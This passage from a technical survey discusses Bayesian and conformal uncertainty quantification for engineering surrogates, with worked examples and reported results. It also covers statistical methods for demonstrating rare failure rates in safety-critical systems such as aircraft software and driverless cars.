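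Intervals with good coverage on held-out data can also be too narrow elsewhere. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) study the common version of variational inference that treats all weights as independent. They prove that, for linear regression with the usual prior, its uncertainties on data like the training data are on average at least as large as the exact ones, although statisticians have long regarded the method's uncertainties as too small.

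Suppose a linear model has one weight for each of two loads, with a $N(0,1)$ prior on each weight. Both loads equal 1 in all ten training cases, and the noise variance is 1. The data then determine the sum of the weights quite well but carry no information about their difference. For a new case with both loads at 1, the approximation gives a variance of 0.18 for the predicted average, nearly twice the exact value of 0.095. For a case with one load at 1 and the other at −1, it again gives 0.18, but the exact value is 2.

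In this second case, the stated standard deviation is less than a third of what it should be. A held-out test with equal loads would show intervals that are slightly too wide and could not reveal the problem. Odgers and colleagues show that the two errors are linked, because the ratio of approximate to exact variance always averages 1 over the principal directions of the exact posterior. Here the ratios are 1.91 and 0.09.

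### Cold posteriors

A separate dispute concerns whether the Bayesian posterior is even the best distribution for making predictions. Analysts can sharpen or flatten a posterior by choosing a temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta\mid D) \propto \big[p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to a temperature of $T = 1$. A lower temperature gives a "cold" posterior, which treats the evidence as stronger than it is. Tempering a normal posterior multiplies its variance by $T$.

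*How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) found that the ordinary posterior predicted worse than a single conventionally trained network, and that cooling it improved its predictions considerably. Neither should happen on average if the prior, the likelihood and the computation are all correct. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They traced the benefit of cooling to data augmentation (training on altered copies of the same images), and it disappeared when they turned augmentation off.

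Two other groups soon found this explanation incomplete. Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021), in *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, built augmentation into the statistical model properly and still saw the effect. Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, produced the effect using augmentation, artificially curated data and bad priors separately. They concluded that a single cause or a simple fix was unlikely. Odgers and colleagues' result adds another cause, since cooling can offset an approximation's excess variance even when the model and prior are correct.

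The latest evidence suggests that the approximation is a major factor. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) tested four families of priors with several approximations on three image datasets, without data augmentation. The choice of prior family made little difference. Cooling markedly improved variational inference, had mixed effects on the Laplace approximation, and mattered less for ensemble-based methods. The paper recommends choosing the approximation first and then tuning the temperature on validation data.

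Tuning the temperature is sensible for prediction, but an applicant who does so can no longer claim that an interval's 95% probability follows from the stated prior and likelihood alone. Because the temperature is fitted to data, testing the result requires cases not used to fit it. Cooling also narrows the intervals, which is dangerous for inputs unlike the training data. Odgers and colleagues found that warmer posteriors, with $T$ above 1, worked better on such inputs.

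### The defense, and the practice of checking

Defenders of Bayesian deep learning accept many of these difficulties. Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, name computation and the choice of priors as its main obstacles but argue that the benefits justify further work. A Bayesian model can use engineering knowledge when data are scarce and refer a case to a human expert when its uncertainty is high. Averaging over several model structures reduces the damage if one of them is wrong.

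They also note that Bayesian methods, unlike conformal prediction, do not need exchangeable data. An analyst can model the dependence between neighboring panels or successive moments of a maneuver. This is an advantage for aircraft data, but it assumes that the analyst has modeled the dependence correctly. If not, the coverage can fail as it did with the groups of ten load cases.

In November 2024, leading researchers in Bayesian machine learning held a seminar on why the field had had so little practical effect. In the seminar report, *Rethinking the Role of Bayesianism in the Age of Modern AI*, Fortuin, Khan and colleagues concede that Bayesian methods often "underdeliver" and that researchers overlook simpler alternatives, including conformal prediction. Some participants blamed poor implementation, while others doubted that Bayes' theorem suits models whose parameters have no real-world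 meaning. The report describes updating a model without complete retraining as a benefit that is hard to get otherwise. This benefit is limited for a certified network, because each update would create a model that the authority had not yet assessed.

Miani also favors the Bayesian approach but writes that it "over-promises but under-delivers" on large models. Miani's thesis develops a posterior that needs much less memory and gives better-calibrated confidence than several established methods. This is progress on computation, but the derivation rests on assumptions that Miani calls extreme.

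The seminar report recommends posterior predictive checks, which compare a fitted model's forecasts with real data. Held-out data make the check stricter, because a model can reproduce its training data too easily. For each held-out case, engineers calculate the predicted probability of a value below the true one. If the predictive distributions are right, these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about five of 100 independent cases should have probabilities below 0.05. If 15 do, far too many panels are weaker than the predicted range, even if so few are stronger than it that the total number of misses looks acceptable.

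Calibrated Bayes means using Bayesian models but judging them by their long-run performance. A convincing check needs enough data, because even with 100 held-out cases, a model with a true coverage of 90% has about a 6% chance of covering at least 95. Engineers can't check a credible interval for an average or a failure rate this way because they never observe the true value. They would need records for many panel types, with a large later test of each, to see how often the earlier intervals had been right.

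## Methods that give Bayesian models a frequentist guarantee

When a check on held-out data shows that a Bayesian model's intervals are too narrow, engineers can correct them using data of the same kind. Most corrections combine the model with conformal prediction. The Bayesian model supplies the score, which determines where the intervals are wide or narrow, and the calibration cases set the overall width. The rank proof works for any model, so the coverage guarantee holds even if the prior or the likelihood is wrong.

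In an invented example, a Gaussian process predicts with a standard deviation of 0.05 for a gentle load case and 0.20 for a hard landing. Its 95% margins are 1.96 standard deviations, or ±0.10 and ±0.39. Engineers divide the size of each of 100 calibration errors by the model's standard deviation for that case and find that the 96th smallest result is 2.60. Replacing 1.96 with 2.60 widens the margins to ±0.13 and ±0.52.

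This multiplies every interval by the same factor, which works if the model is equally overconfident everywhere. If it is overconfident only about hard landings, coverage will be right on average but too low for hard landings. In the NVIDIA team's crash study, the Gaussian-process model's stated uncertainty did not rise with its errors in the two runs dominated by rebound, and no common factor could have corrected that.

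### Conformal Bayes

Setting calibration cases aside leaves fewer for training. Full conformal prediction, the original form of the method, avoids this split. Engineers propose a value $y$ for the new output, add it to the data as if they had observed it, and refit the model. They score each case by its posterior predictive density under the refitted model. For a 95% set, they keep $y$ unless its density ranks among the lowest 5%. The refitting treats all $n+1$ cases alike, so the rank proof still applies. But engineers must compute a new posterior for every proposed value, perhaps a hundred for each new input.

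Fong and Holmes (2021), in *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, found a way to skip the refitting. They draw parameter settings $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_T$ from the ordinary posterior once, then give each a weight that depends on the proposed value:

$$w_t(y) = \frac{f_{\theta_t}(y\mid x_{n+1})}{\sum_s f_{\theta_s}(y\mid x_{n+1})}.$$

Here $f_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the likelihood of the output $y$. Parameter settings that give the proposed value a higher likelihood get more weight, as they would in a real refit. The weights become unreliable if one extra case would change the posterior a lot, and the guarantee is then only approximate. *What "Form" of Uncertainty Does Conformal Prediction Quantify?* (2026) instead uses the prior and the posterior to bound the size of the full conformal set, without refitting for each proposed value.

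Fong and Holmes tested the method on 442 diabetes patients, using ten measurements to predict how far the disease would progress. They aimed for 80% coverage and averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data. They compared a reasonable prior on the noise with one that forced the noise estimate to be far too small. Interval lengths are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Prior on the noise | Bayesian coverage | Bayesian length | Conformal coverage | Conformal length |
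|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Far too small | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |

With the good prior, adding the guarantee lengthened the intervals by less than 2%. Sampling from the posterior took more than 20 seconds, and the computation for all the test patients then took under a second.

The method also works within groups, such as the stringers of a fuselage. In a simulation with five groups of ten cases, the model wrongly assumed that the noise was the same in every group. The Bayesian intervals had a target coverage of 80% and covered 83% of cases overall, but only 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. Ranking the scores within each group brought coverage in all five to between 79% and 84%. The intervals doubled in length in the noisiest group and shrank by two thirds in the quietest.

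A Bayesian could get a similar result by giving each group its own noise level, but would first have to notice that the noise differs between groups. When the noise was the same in all groups, the conformal intervals were 13% longer than the Bayesian ones. Ten cases per group are too few for a higher coverage target, since a finite 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 cases per group.

The prior still affects the width of conformal intervals, but not their coverage guarantee. Deliu and Liseo describe a theorem by Peter Hoff on full conformal prediction with a version of the posterior predictive density as the score. Under certain conditions, no other procedure with the same or higher coverage gives smaller sets on average over the prior. In Deliu and Liseo's simulation, each dataset had 20 counts of successes, each from 20 trials with a true success rate of 0.7. When strong priors conflicted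 with the data, the coverage of credible intervals fell below the 90% target, while conformal intervals stayed above it but became wider. The conformal intervals were narrowest when the prior mean was near 0.7.

### Whether the result is still a posterior probability

The 80% attached to a conformal interval is how often the procedure produces intervals that contain the true value, which can differ from the posterior probability that a particular interval does. In the diabetes test with the bad prior, someone who believed that prior would calculate a posterior probability of about 96% for a typical conformal interval, assuming a roughly normal predictive distribution.

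A second test by Fong and Holmes, which classified 569 breast tumors as benign or malignant, shows the difference more clearly. The target was again 80%, and the Bayesian sets contained the right answer for 99.0% of tumors. Conformal calibration lowered this to 81.2%, but the sets contained only 0.81 labels on average, so at least 19% of them were empty. An empty set has a posterior probability of zero, and a doctor who receives one knows it is wrong. The procedure still has valid 80% coverage because the sets for the other tumors contain the right answer often enough.

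A calibrated interval also doesn't provide the whole predictive distribution needed for the earlier calculation of the best design value. The guarantee again requires the assumption of exchangeability, at least within groups, which a purely Bayesian model of dependent data can avoid.

Even with conformal calibration, the distribution of the calibration data can act as a prior. *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (Aditi and Becker, 2026) trains a network to estimate fidelity, which is how closely a quantum state matches its target, and calibrates the network's intervals by conformal prediction. If researchers choose the distribution of calibration states, the coverage guarantee is an average over that distribution. The paper's best variant calibrates separately within ranges of true fidelity, which brings the guarantee closer to one for the particular state. Likewise,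 if engineers calibrate on randomly sampled load cases, the guarantee is an average over the distribution they sampled from.

Fong and Holmes recommend reporting both intervals because they are used to answer different questions. A large gap between the two is an informal sign that the model is wrong. Fong and Holmes find the Bayesian argument more persuasive for an expert with a carefully chosen prior, but only under the strict assumption that the model is correct.

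### Gaussian processes for nuclear steam generators

Deposits gradually clog the steam generators of some nuclear reactors, and the French electricity company EDF predicts this with a slow simulation. In *Conformal Approach To Gaussian Process Surrogate Evaluation With Coverage Guarantees*, Jaber, Blot and colleagues (2024) fitted Gaussian processes to 800 runs of this seven-input simulation and tested them on another 200.

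Such runs are too expensive to set aside for calibration, so the team used a method called the jackknife+. It leaves out one run at a time, fits the model to the others, and records the error on the missing run. Jaber and colleagues divide that error by the standard deviation $\sigma_{-i}$ that the model stated there, raised to a chosen power $\beta$:

$$R_i = \frac{|y_i - \mu_{-i}(x_i)|}{\sigma_{-i}(x_i)^{\beta}}.$$

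For a new input, each leave-one-out model $\mu_{-i}$ makes a prediction. The team scales $R_i$ by the standard deviation at the new input, then adds it to and subtracts it from that prediction. The ends of the interval are percentiles of the results.

Since each run serves for both training and calibration, the proof guarantees coverage of only $1-2\alpha$, or 90% for a nominal 95% interval. A more cautious "min-max" variant starts from the lowest and highest of the leave-one-out predictions and guarantees the full 95%. With the smoothest of the three kernels and $\beta = 0.5$, coverage on the test runs was:

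| Target | Credible interval | Scaled jackknife+ | Scaled min-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.0% | 85.5% | 91.0% |
| 95% | 88.5% | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| 99% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 98.5% |

The scaled jackknife+ had coverage above its guaranteed minimum at the 90% and 95% targets. At the 99% target, it covered 96.0% of the test runs, below the guaranteed 98%. However, that guarantee is an average over training sets, and these results come from one training set and 200 test runs. The method missed the team's own acceptance threshold at every target, whichever kernel and power they used. The min-max variant met all three thresholds with the smoothest kernel. At the 95% target, its intervals were 12% wider than the credible intervals.

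All the kernels predicted the simulation very well, scoring at least 0.99 on a measure like $R^2$, but the 90% credible intervals covered 96% of test runs with the roughest kernel and 85% with the smoothest. The roughest kernel's intervals were almost three times as wide as the smoothest's. A high $R^2$ therefore gives little assurance about the intervals.

The Bayesian standard deviation contributed less than expected from the method's design. At the 95% target with the smoothest kernel, the rank correlation between interval width and actual error was 0.28 for credible intervals, 0.46 for scaled min-max intervals and 0.61 for plain min-max intervals. The plain intervals do not use the standard deviation, and their width varies only because the leave-one-out models' predictions differ. Scaling by the standard deviation made the intervals only about 2% narrower.

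*Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction* (2024) notes that the guarantee holds for independent random runs, such as those with inputs drawn uniformly over their range. EDF's runs were random, but engineers often place runs deliberately to fill gaps. *AK-MCS-C2* (2026) uses the same intervals in an active method for estimating failure probabilities. Active methods choose new runs based on earlier results, so those runs are not exchangeable with the cases the surrogate will later predict.

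### Melev and Kauermann's correction

Melev and Kauermann propose a correction that keeps the predictive distribution but changes which of its quantiles bound the interval. A 90% credible interval normally runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. They replace these with the quantiles $q$ and $1-q$, and use a second dataset to choose $q$ so that the intervals contain at least 90% of the outputs. An overconfident model might need the 1% and 99% quantiles.

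This is close to split conformal prediction with a score based on how far into the tails of the predictive distribution an output falls, but it lacks the $n+1$ correction. With the 30 calibration cases in their simulation, the rule needs to cover only 27, which gives an average coverage of 87% if the search for $q$ is fine enough. Conformal prediction would cover 28, for an average of 90.3%.

Melev and Kauermann leave it to future work to show how far coverage on new cases can fall below coverage on the calibration cases. If the cases are independent, the binomial condition already gives this limit. With 30 calibration cases, 95% confidence of at least 90% coverage requires covering all 30.

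In the regression with 21 priors, the correction restored 90% coverage for prior means between −5 and 5. Outside that range, coverage fell again because the outputs lay where the predictive distribution had almost no probability. The required $q$ can be as small as $10^{-40}$, which corresponds to a quantile about 13 standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. Melev and Kauermann estimated quantiles from random samples, and a sample of any practical size would almost certainly not contain a value that extreme.

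The limit comes from the choice of scale. If engineers divide the error by the predictive standard deviation, the same case has a score of about 13, which any computer can handle. For a normal predictive distribution, this score ranks the cases in the same order, so the method could have kept its coverage at every prior mean. But the intervals would have been very wide, because a bad prior had pulled the predictions at their centers away from the data. An engineer who finds that a model needs 13 standard deviations to cover its calibration data should replace the prior.

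### Snell and Griffiths's distribution for the expected loss

The methods above use frequentist calibration to correct a Bayesian model. *Conformal Prediction as Bayesian Quadrature* (Snell and Griffiths, 2025) instead gives the calibration step a Bayesian interpretation. It was one of six papers to win an outstanding paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML (AIhub, *Congratulations to the #ICML2025 award winners!*, 2025).

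These methods start from conformal risk control, which was used to choose $\lambda$, the amount by which the boxes around railway signals are enlarged. Conformal risk control keeps the expected loss at or below $\alpha$ on average over possible calibration sets, so the expected loss for the particular set used can be higher than $\alpha$.

Suppose engineers could rank all possible future cases from the smallest loss to the largest. The quantile function $K(t)$ is the loss at position $t$ in this ranking, where $t$ runs from 0 to 1, and the area under its curve is the expected loss. A calibration set gives $n$ points on the curve. Engineers know the height of each point, which is an observed loss, but not its position or the shape of the curve between the points.

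Snell and Griffiths deal with the shape by assuming the worst. The curve never falls, so between two neighboring points it can be no higher than the right-hand one. After the last point, it can be no higher than the maximum possible loss $B$. If $u_i$ is the gap between neighboring positions and $\ell_{(i)}$ is the $i$-th smallest loss, with $\ell_{(n+1)} = B$, then

$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} u_i\,\ell_{(i)}.$$

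This holds for every possible curve through the points, so it holds whatever prior an analyst puts on the curve's shape.

The positions are unknown, but their distribution is not. If the losses are independent draws from a continuous distribution, the positions are $n$ random points spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The $n+1$ gaps then follow a Dirichlet distribution with all its parameters equal to 1, which makes every way of dividing the interval equally likely. Putting random gaps $U_i$ from this distribution into the sum gives a random bound:

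$$L^+ = \sum_{i=1}^{n+1} U_i\,\ell_{(i)}.$$

Each gap averages $1/(n+1)$, so the mean of $L^+$ is the sum of the observed losses plus $B$, divided by $n+1$. Conformal risk control keeps this mean at or below $\alpha$. Snell and Griffiths use the whole distribution of $L^+$ and choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which $L^+$ is at most $\alpha$ with at least 95% probability.

For example, suppose nine calibration cases all have a loss of zero and the maximum loss is 1. The mean of $L^+$ is 0.10, but its 95% upper limit is 0.28. With 59 such cases, the upper limit falls just below 0.05, which matches the 59-run rule used by nuclear engineers.

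### The two experiments

In the synthetic experiment, each case had four independent chances to fail, each with probability $1-\lambda$, and the loss was the share that failed. The true expected loss was therefore $1-\lambda$, and the limit was 0.40. In each of 10,000 trials, Snell and Griffiths chose $\lambda$ from ten calibration cases. The expected loss exceeded the limit in 20.92% of trials with conformal risk control and in 0.11% with their method.

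The method was allowed to fail in 5% of trials but failed in only 0.11%, so it was much more cautious than necessary. Its expected loss averaged 0.18, less than half the limit, compared with 0.34 for conformal risk control. Assuming the worst about the curve's shape and the maximum loss has a large effect when there are only ten cases.

The second experiment used MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. A model lists the kinds of object in a photograph, and the loss is the fraction of the kinds present that it omits. Each of the 10,000 random splits had 1,000 calibration images and 3,952 test images. The third method, risk-controlling prediction sets, is frequentist and is also meant to give high confidence about the calibration set in hand.

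| Method | Splits that exceeded the limit | Average labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 43.76% | 2.93 |
| Snell and Griffiths | 5.11% | 3.04 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | 0% | 3.57 |

Here the new method came very close to its 5% allowance, and its lists were only 4% longer than those of conformal risk control. The 43.76% is consistent with conformal risk control's guarantee, which is only that the loss is acceptable on average over calibration sets.

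The stricter frequentist method did badly on length partly because Snell and Griffiths ran it with Hoeffding's inequality, which does not account for how spread out the losses are. With 1,000 cases and 95% confidence, that inequality requires the calibration loss to be 3.9 percentage points below the limit. A comparison using one of the tighter frequentist bounds would be fairer.

### How much of the gain is Bayesian

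The simplest case is a loss of 1 when an interval misses and 0 when it doesn't. If engineers use the $k$-th smallest calibration score as the threshold, $n-k$ cases have a loss of 1, and the maximum loss adds one more. $L^+$ is then the sum of $n+1-k$ gaps, so

$$1 - L^+ \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

This is the same Beta distribution that describes the coverage of a single calibration set. With 100 cases, a 90% target and 95% confidence, Snell and Griffiths's method chooses the 96th-smallest score, as a classical tolerance limit does. They acknowledge that their method builds on Wilks's work.

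This calculation uses no prior information. Most of the fall from 43.76% to 5.11% probably comes from replacing a marginal guarantee with one about the specific calibration set used, a change that frequentist methods can also make. The paper's more distinctive contribution is to graded losses, where the Dirichlet distribution gives a convenient bound that was much less conservative than the one from Hoeffding's inequality.

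The claim that the bound holds for every prior also needs qualifying, because it covers any prior on the curve between the points but not every prior on the losses themselves. The gaps follow the Dirichlet distribution before anyone sees the losses, and the method assumes that they still do afterwards. An analyst with real prior knowledge wouldn't accept that assumption. Suppose she is almost certain that losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that the expected loss is 0.5, and a single calibration case then has a loss of 0.01. The formula gives a 39% probability that the expected loss is at most 0.40. She would put that probability close to zero and attribute the low loss to luck.

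Snell and Griffiths quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who imagined that an astronaut leaving for Mars would rather hear the probability that this spacecraft will last than a confidence statement about an imaginary population of similar ones. Their method only partly provides this. It uses the real calibration set instead of imaginary ones, but the expected loss is still an average over all future cases. The stress engineer with one load case would need a probability for that case, which requires a model of how the error depends on the inputs.

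Later papers have mostly extended the method. *Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) combines it with Fong and Holmes's scores, using a Bayesian model to shape the intervals and the Dirichlet bound to set their width. The paper states the result as coverage of $1-\alpha$ with confidence $1-\beta$, which is the form of a tolerance limit. *Weighted Bayesian Conformal Prediction* (2026) points out that the Dirichlet distribution is exact only if the cases in service come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Snell and Griffiths also assume this, along with a known maximum loss, and say that the guarantee fails if either assumption is false.

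## Demonstrating rare failure rates with and without a prior

The intervals discussed so far may miss the true value 5% or 10% of the time. A failure that can kill has to be much rarer. In the fuselage example, a failure could be a load case in which the network overstates the reserve factor by more than 0.30. A system's probability of failure on demand is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen use. Tests of a good system will often show no failures, so engineers have to bound this probability from successes alone.

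### What failure-free tests show

Suppose a system fails on each demand with an unknown probability $x$, and engineers test it on $n$ independent demands drawn at random from those it will meet in service. The chance that it passes every test is $(1-x)^n$. The classical bound is the value of $x$ at which this chance falls to a small number $\alpha$:

$$x_{\max} = 1-\alpha^{1/n}.$$

Suppose $n$ is large enough to bring the bound down to a limit fixed in advance. A system whose true failure probability is above that limit then passes all $n$ tests with probability at most $\alpha$. With 100 tests and $\alpha = 0.05$, the bound is about 3%. The 59-run rule for reactor simulations comes from the same calculation with a bound of 5%.

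To claim a failure probability below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, engineers need 2,995 tests without a failure, the smallest $n$ for which $0.999^n \le 0.05$. ISO 21448, an international safety standard for road vehicles, gives the corresponding formula for distance driven. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the required distance is $-\ln\alpha$ divided by the acceptable rate of failures, where $\alpha$ is one minus the confidence level.

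Systems that meet the requirement often fail such a test. A system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 74% chance of passing all 2,995 tests, and one that fails once in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance. After a failure, the engineers cannot simply extend the test, because that would give an unacceptable system extra chances to pass. They can decide in advance to allow one failure, but then they need about 4,740 tests.

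A Bayesian can do the calculation with a complete prior. With a uniform prior, the probability after $n$ successes that $x$ is at most $p$ is $1-(1-p)^{n+1}$, so the same claim takes 2,994 tests, one fewer than before. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who want to assume little, puts more weight near 0 and 1, and about 1,920 tests are then enough. This reduction of more than 1,000 tests comes entirely from the shape of the prior.

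### One failure in a billion hours

For the most dangerous failures of aircraft systems, the usual target is around one failure in a billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. With a thousand copies running in parallel, the test would still last more than three centuries. A significant change to the software could also invalidate the results.

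Two papers established this limit in 1993: Butler and Finelli's *The infeasibility of quantifying the reliability of life-critical real-time software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of ultrahigh dependability for software-based systems*. Using a prior doesn't remove the limit unless the prior already contains strong evidence of safety. With a flat prior on the failure rate, the probability that a system with $t$ failure-free hours survives another $s$ hours is

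$$\frac{t}{t+s}.$$

Under the formula, a system that has run for some time without failing has only an even chance of running as long again. After 10,000 failure-free hours, it has a 95% chance of running without failure for only the next 526 hours.

That may still be enough for a small first deployment, and further safe operation then supports a slightly larger one. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2021), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, develop a related argument for driverless cars, aiming for moderate but useful confidence before the cars are widely used.

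Engineers can also shorten a test by dividing the claim into parts. Automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for no reason, but this doesn't always cause a collision. If one false braking in 100 caused a collision, the acceptable rate of false braking would be 100 times the acceptable rate of collisions, and the test could be one-hundredth as long. The engineers would then need evidence that the rate is one in 100. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed this and other ways of reducing road tests, found substantial shortcomings in all of them, and concluded that none could fully replace driving on real roads.

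### Conservative Bayesian inference

An engineer may have good reasons to expect a system to be safe but no basis for drawing a complete prior curve. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial statement of belief. In its simplest form, the assessor chooses an engineering goal $\epsilon$, stricter than the limit $p$ that the tests must support, and states a probability $\theta$ that the system meets the goal:

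$$P(x \le \epsilon) = \theta.$$

Infinitely many priors agree with this statement. The method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior probability that $x$ is at most $p$.

When all $n$ tests succeed, the least favorable prior is easy to work out. Each possible value of $x$ contributes to the posterior in proportion to its prior probability and to $(1-x)^n$, the chance that a system with that value passes. This chance falls as $x$ rises. Among the systems that meet the goal, those exactly at $\epsilon$ get the least support from a clean record, so the worst case puts all of $\theta$ there. The other $1-\theta$ does the most damage just above $p$, where a system breaks the limit but is as likely as possible to pass anyway. No probability goes between $\epsilon$ and $p$, because systems there also satisfy the claim. Bayes' rule then gives

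$$P(x \le p \mid n \text{ successes}) \;\ge\; \frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

For a goal of 1 in 10,000 and a limit of 1 in 1,000, the table shows how many failure-free tests the assessor needs for 95% confidence and what confidence the classical 2,995 tests would provide.

| Prior belief that the system meets the goal | Tests needed for 95% | Confidence after 2,995 tests |
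|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,710 | 62.2% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 93.7% |
| 90% | 830 | 99.3% |
| 95% | 0 | 99.6% |

An assessor who starts with 95% belief in the goal needs no tests, since meeting the goal also means meeting the limit. The method is conservative about everything the assessor does not specify, but it uses $\theta$ as stated.

It also can't support a limit stricter than the goal, however many tests the system passes. As the limit approaches the goal, the number of tests needed grows without bound, because a system just above the limit fails almost as rarely as one at the goal. With $\theta = 0.9$, the method needs more tests than the classical one when the limit is less than about a third above the goal.

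### Why 830 and 2,995 are not rival answers

The classical 95% is a property of the test procedure, while the Bayesian 95% is the probability that this system meets the limit, given the assessor's prior belief and the test results. The reduction from 2,995 tests to 830 therefore does not show that the Bayesian method is more efficient, because the two percentages measure different things and the Bayesian calculation uses evidence that the classical one leaves out.

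Writing the Bayesian result as odds makes the connection clearer:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\times\frac{(1-\epsilon)^n}{(1-p)^n}.$$

The second fraction is the chance that a system at the goal passes, divided by the chance that one at the limit passes. Statisticians call these the power and the size of the test. Ritmeester (2026), in *No prior over nuisance parameters is required for credible intervals*, shows that rejecting the null hypothesis in any frequentist test multiplies a person's odds against that hypothesis by power divided by size. Here the null hypothesis is that the system is unacceptable, and a clean record rejects it. For 2,995 tests, the factor is 0.741 divided by 0.050, or about 15.

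If only one system in 100 submitted for approval met the goal and the rest were just above the limit, passing all 2,995 tests would raise the probability that a given system was acceptable from 1% to only 13%. The classical guarantee would still hold, since only 5% of the unacceptable systems would pass. But so many more unacceptable systems than good ones would be submitted that most of the systems that passed would be unacceptable.

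### Priors that only look cautious

A uniform prior gives a 99.9% probability that a safety system fails more often than once in 1,000 demands. It still requires fewer tests (2,994) than a conservative assessor who is 50% confident in the much stricter goal would need (3,270). Most of the uniform prior's probability is on terrible systems, such as ones that fail half the time, and a few successes are enough to rule those out. The conservative assessor's doubt is concentrated on failure rates just above the limit, which take thousands of successes to rule out.

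Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, measured how much the exact shape of a uniform prior can matter. They calculated how many failure-free tests would support the claim that a system has about a 99% probability of handling its next 46 demands without failure. With the uniform prior, the answer was 4,602. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of the failure probability, with boundaries at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and looked for the least favorable prior that agreed with them. The requirement rose to 46,861 tests. An assessor who can justify only those three probabilities but uses the uniform prior would therefore run about 42,000 fewer tests because of an assumption that has no evidence behind it.

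No single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that using the worst case for one kind of claim to support another leads to unjustified optimism. Suppose an assessor with $\theta = 0.9$ has seen 300 successes in the earlier example. The prior that maximizes the expected failure probability puts the doubtful 10% at about 1 in 280, where the failure probability is high but the system still has a reasonable chance of passing. Using this prior to judge the limit of 1 in 1,000 gives 96% confidence. The prior least favorable for that limit gives 92%, which is below the 95% target.

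The guarantee also holds only within the chosen statistical model. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, compares conservative inference with a model that has a separate accident rate for each of five kinds of driving conditions. In Popov's invented example with 500 accident-free miles, conservative inference gives 54% confidence that the overall accident rate is at most 2 in 1,000 miles, but the detailed model gives only 36%.

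The 54% is too high because the calculation places the entire 41% prior belief at a rate of 1 in 1,000, although that belief covered rates of up to 2 in 1,000. Placing it at 2 in 1,000, the least favorable position, leaves the confidence at 41%. This is still higher than the detailed model's 36%, so Popov's main criticism stands. A method that is conservative about one overall rate can be optimistic compared with a model in which the rate depends on driving conditions and the mix of conditions is uncertain.

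### Driverless cars

The best-known applications of the method are two studies of road testing. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) extended conservative inference to test records that include failures, and the 2020 study also accounted for changes of vehicle version or city. Both respond to a widely cited RAND Corporation study that used classical statistics to calculate how far driverless cars must drive to demonstrate their safety.

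Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, the RAND method requires 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Zhao and colleagues suppose a developer wants a car 100 times safer than human drivers. Conservative inference requires 69 million fatality-free miles if the prior belief that the car meets this goal is 90%, and 476 million if it is 10%. Both calculations assume that every mile carries the same risk, that miles are independent, and that neither the car nor its environment changes, but developers keep updating their cars. Zhao and colleagues defend a constant rate as a first approximation if a separate safety system, such as one that brings the car to a stop, prevents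 most accidents whatever the main software does.

A failure during the test can increase the number of tests the conservative assessor needs by much more than a clean record reduces it. The assessor now has to state a lower bound on the failure probability, because the least favorable prior may put the good systems at that bound. A system that almost never fails is very unlikely to produce a failure, so observing one is strong evidence against such a system. In the earlier example with $\theta = 0.9$, suppose the failure probability cannot be lower than one in a million per demand. One failure then raises the requirement from 830 tests to about 7,660, compared with 4,740 for a classical test designed to allow one failure. If a perfect system is possible, the least favorable prior puts all the good systems at zero, and a single failure rules them out, so no amount of further testing can support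 the claim.

Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can have a fatality rate below one in $10^{15}$ miles. They consider a test with 43 deaths and a claim that the car is 20% safer than human drivers. Supporting that claim takes 6.4 billion miles with a uniform prior and 79 billion with conservative inference and 90% prior belief. Forty-three deaths in 79 billion miles is one per 1.8 billion, a rate 16 times better than the one claimed. The large difference between the two distances depends mostly on the assumed lower limit, for which there is little direct evidence. The paper also lists a classical figure of 4.97 billion miles, but for the weaker claim that such a car is safer than human drivers at all.

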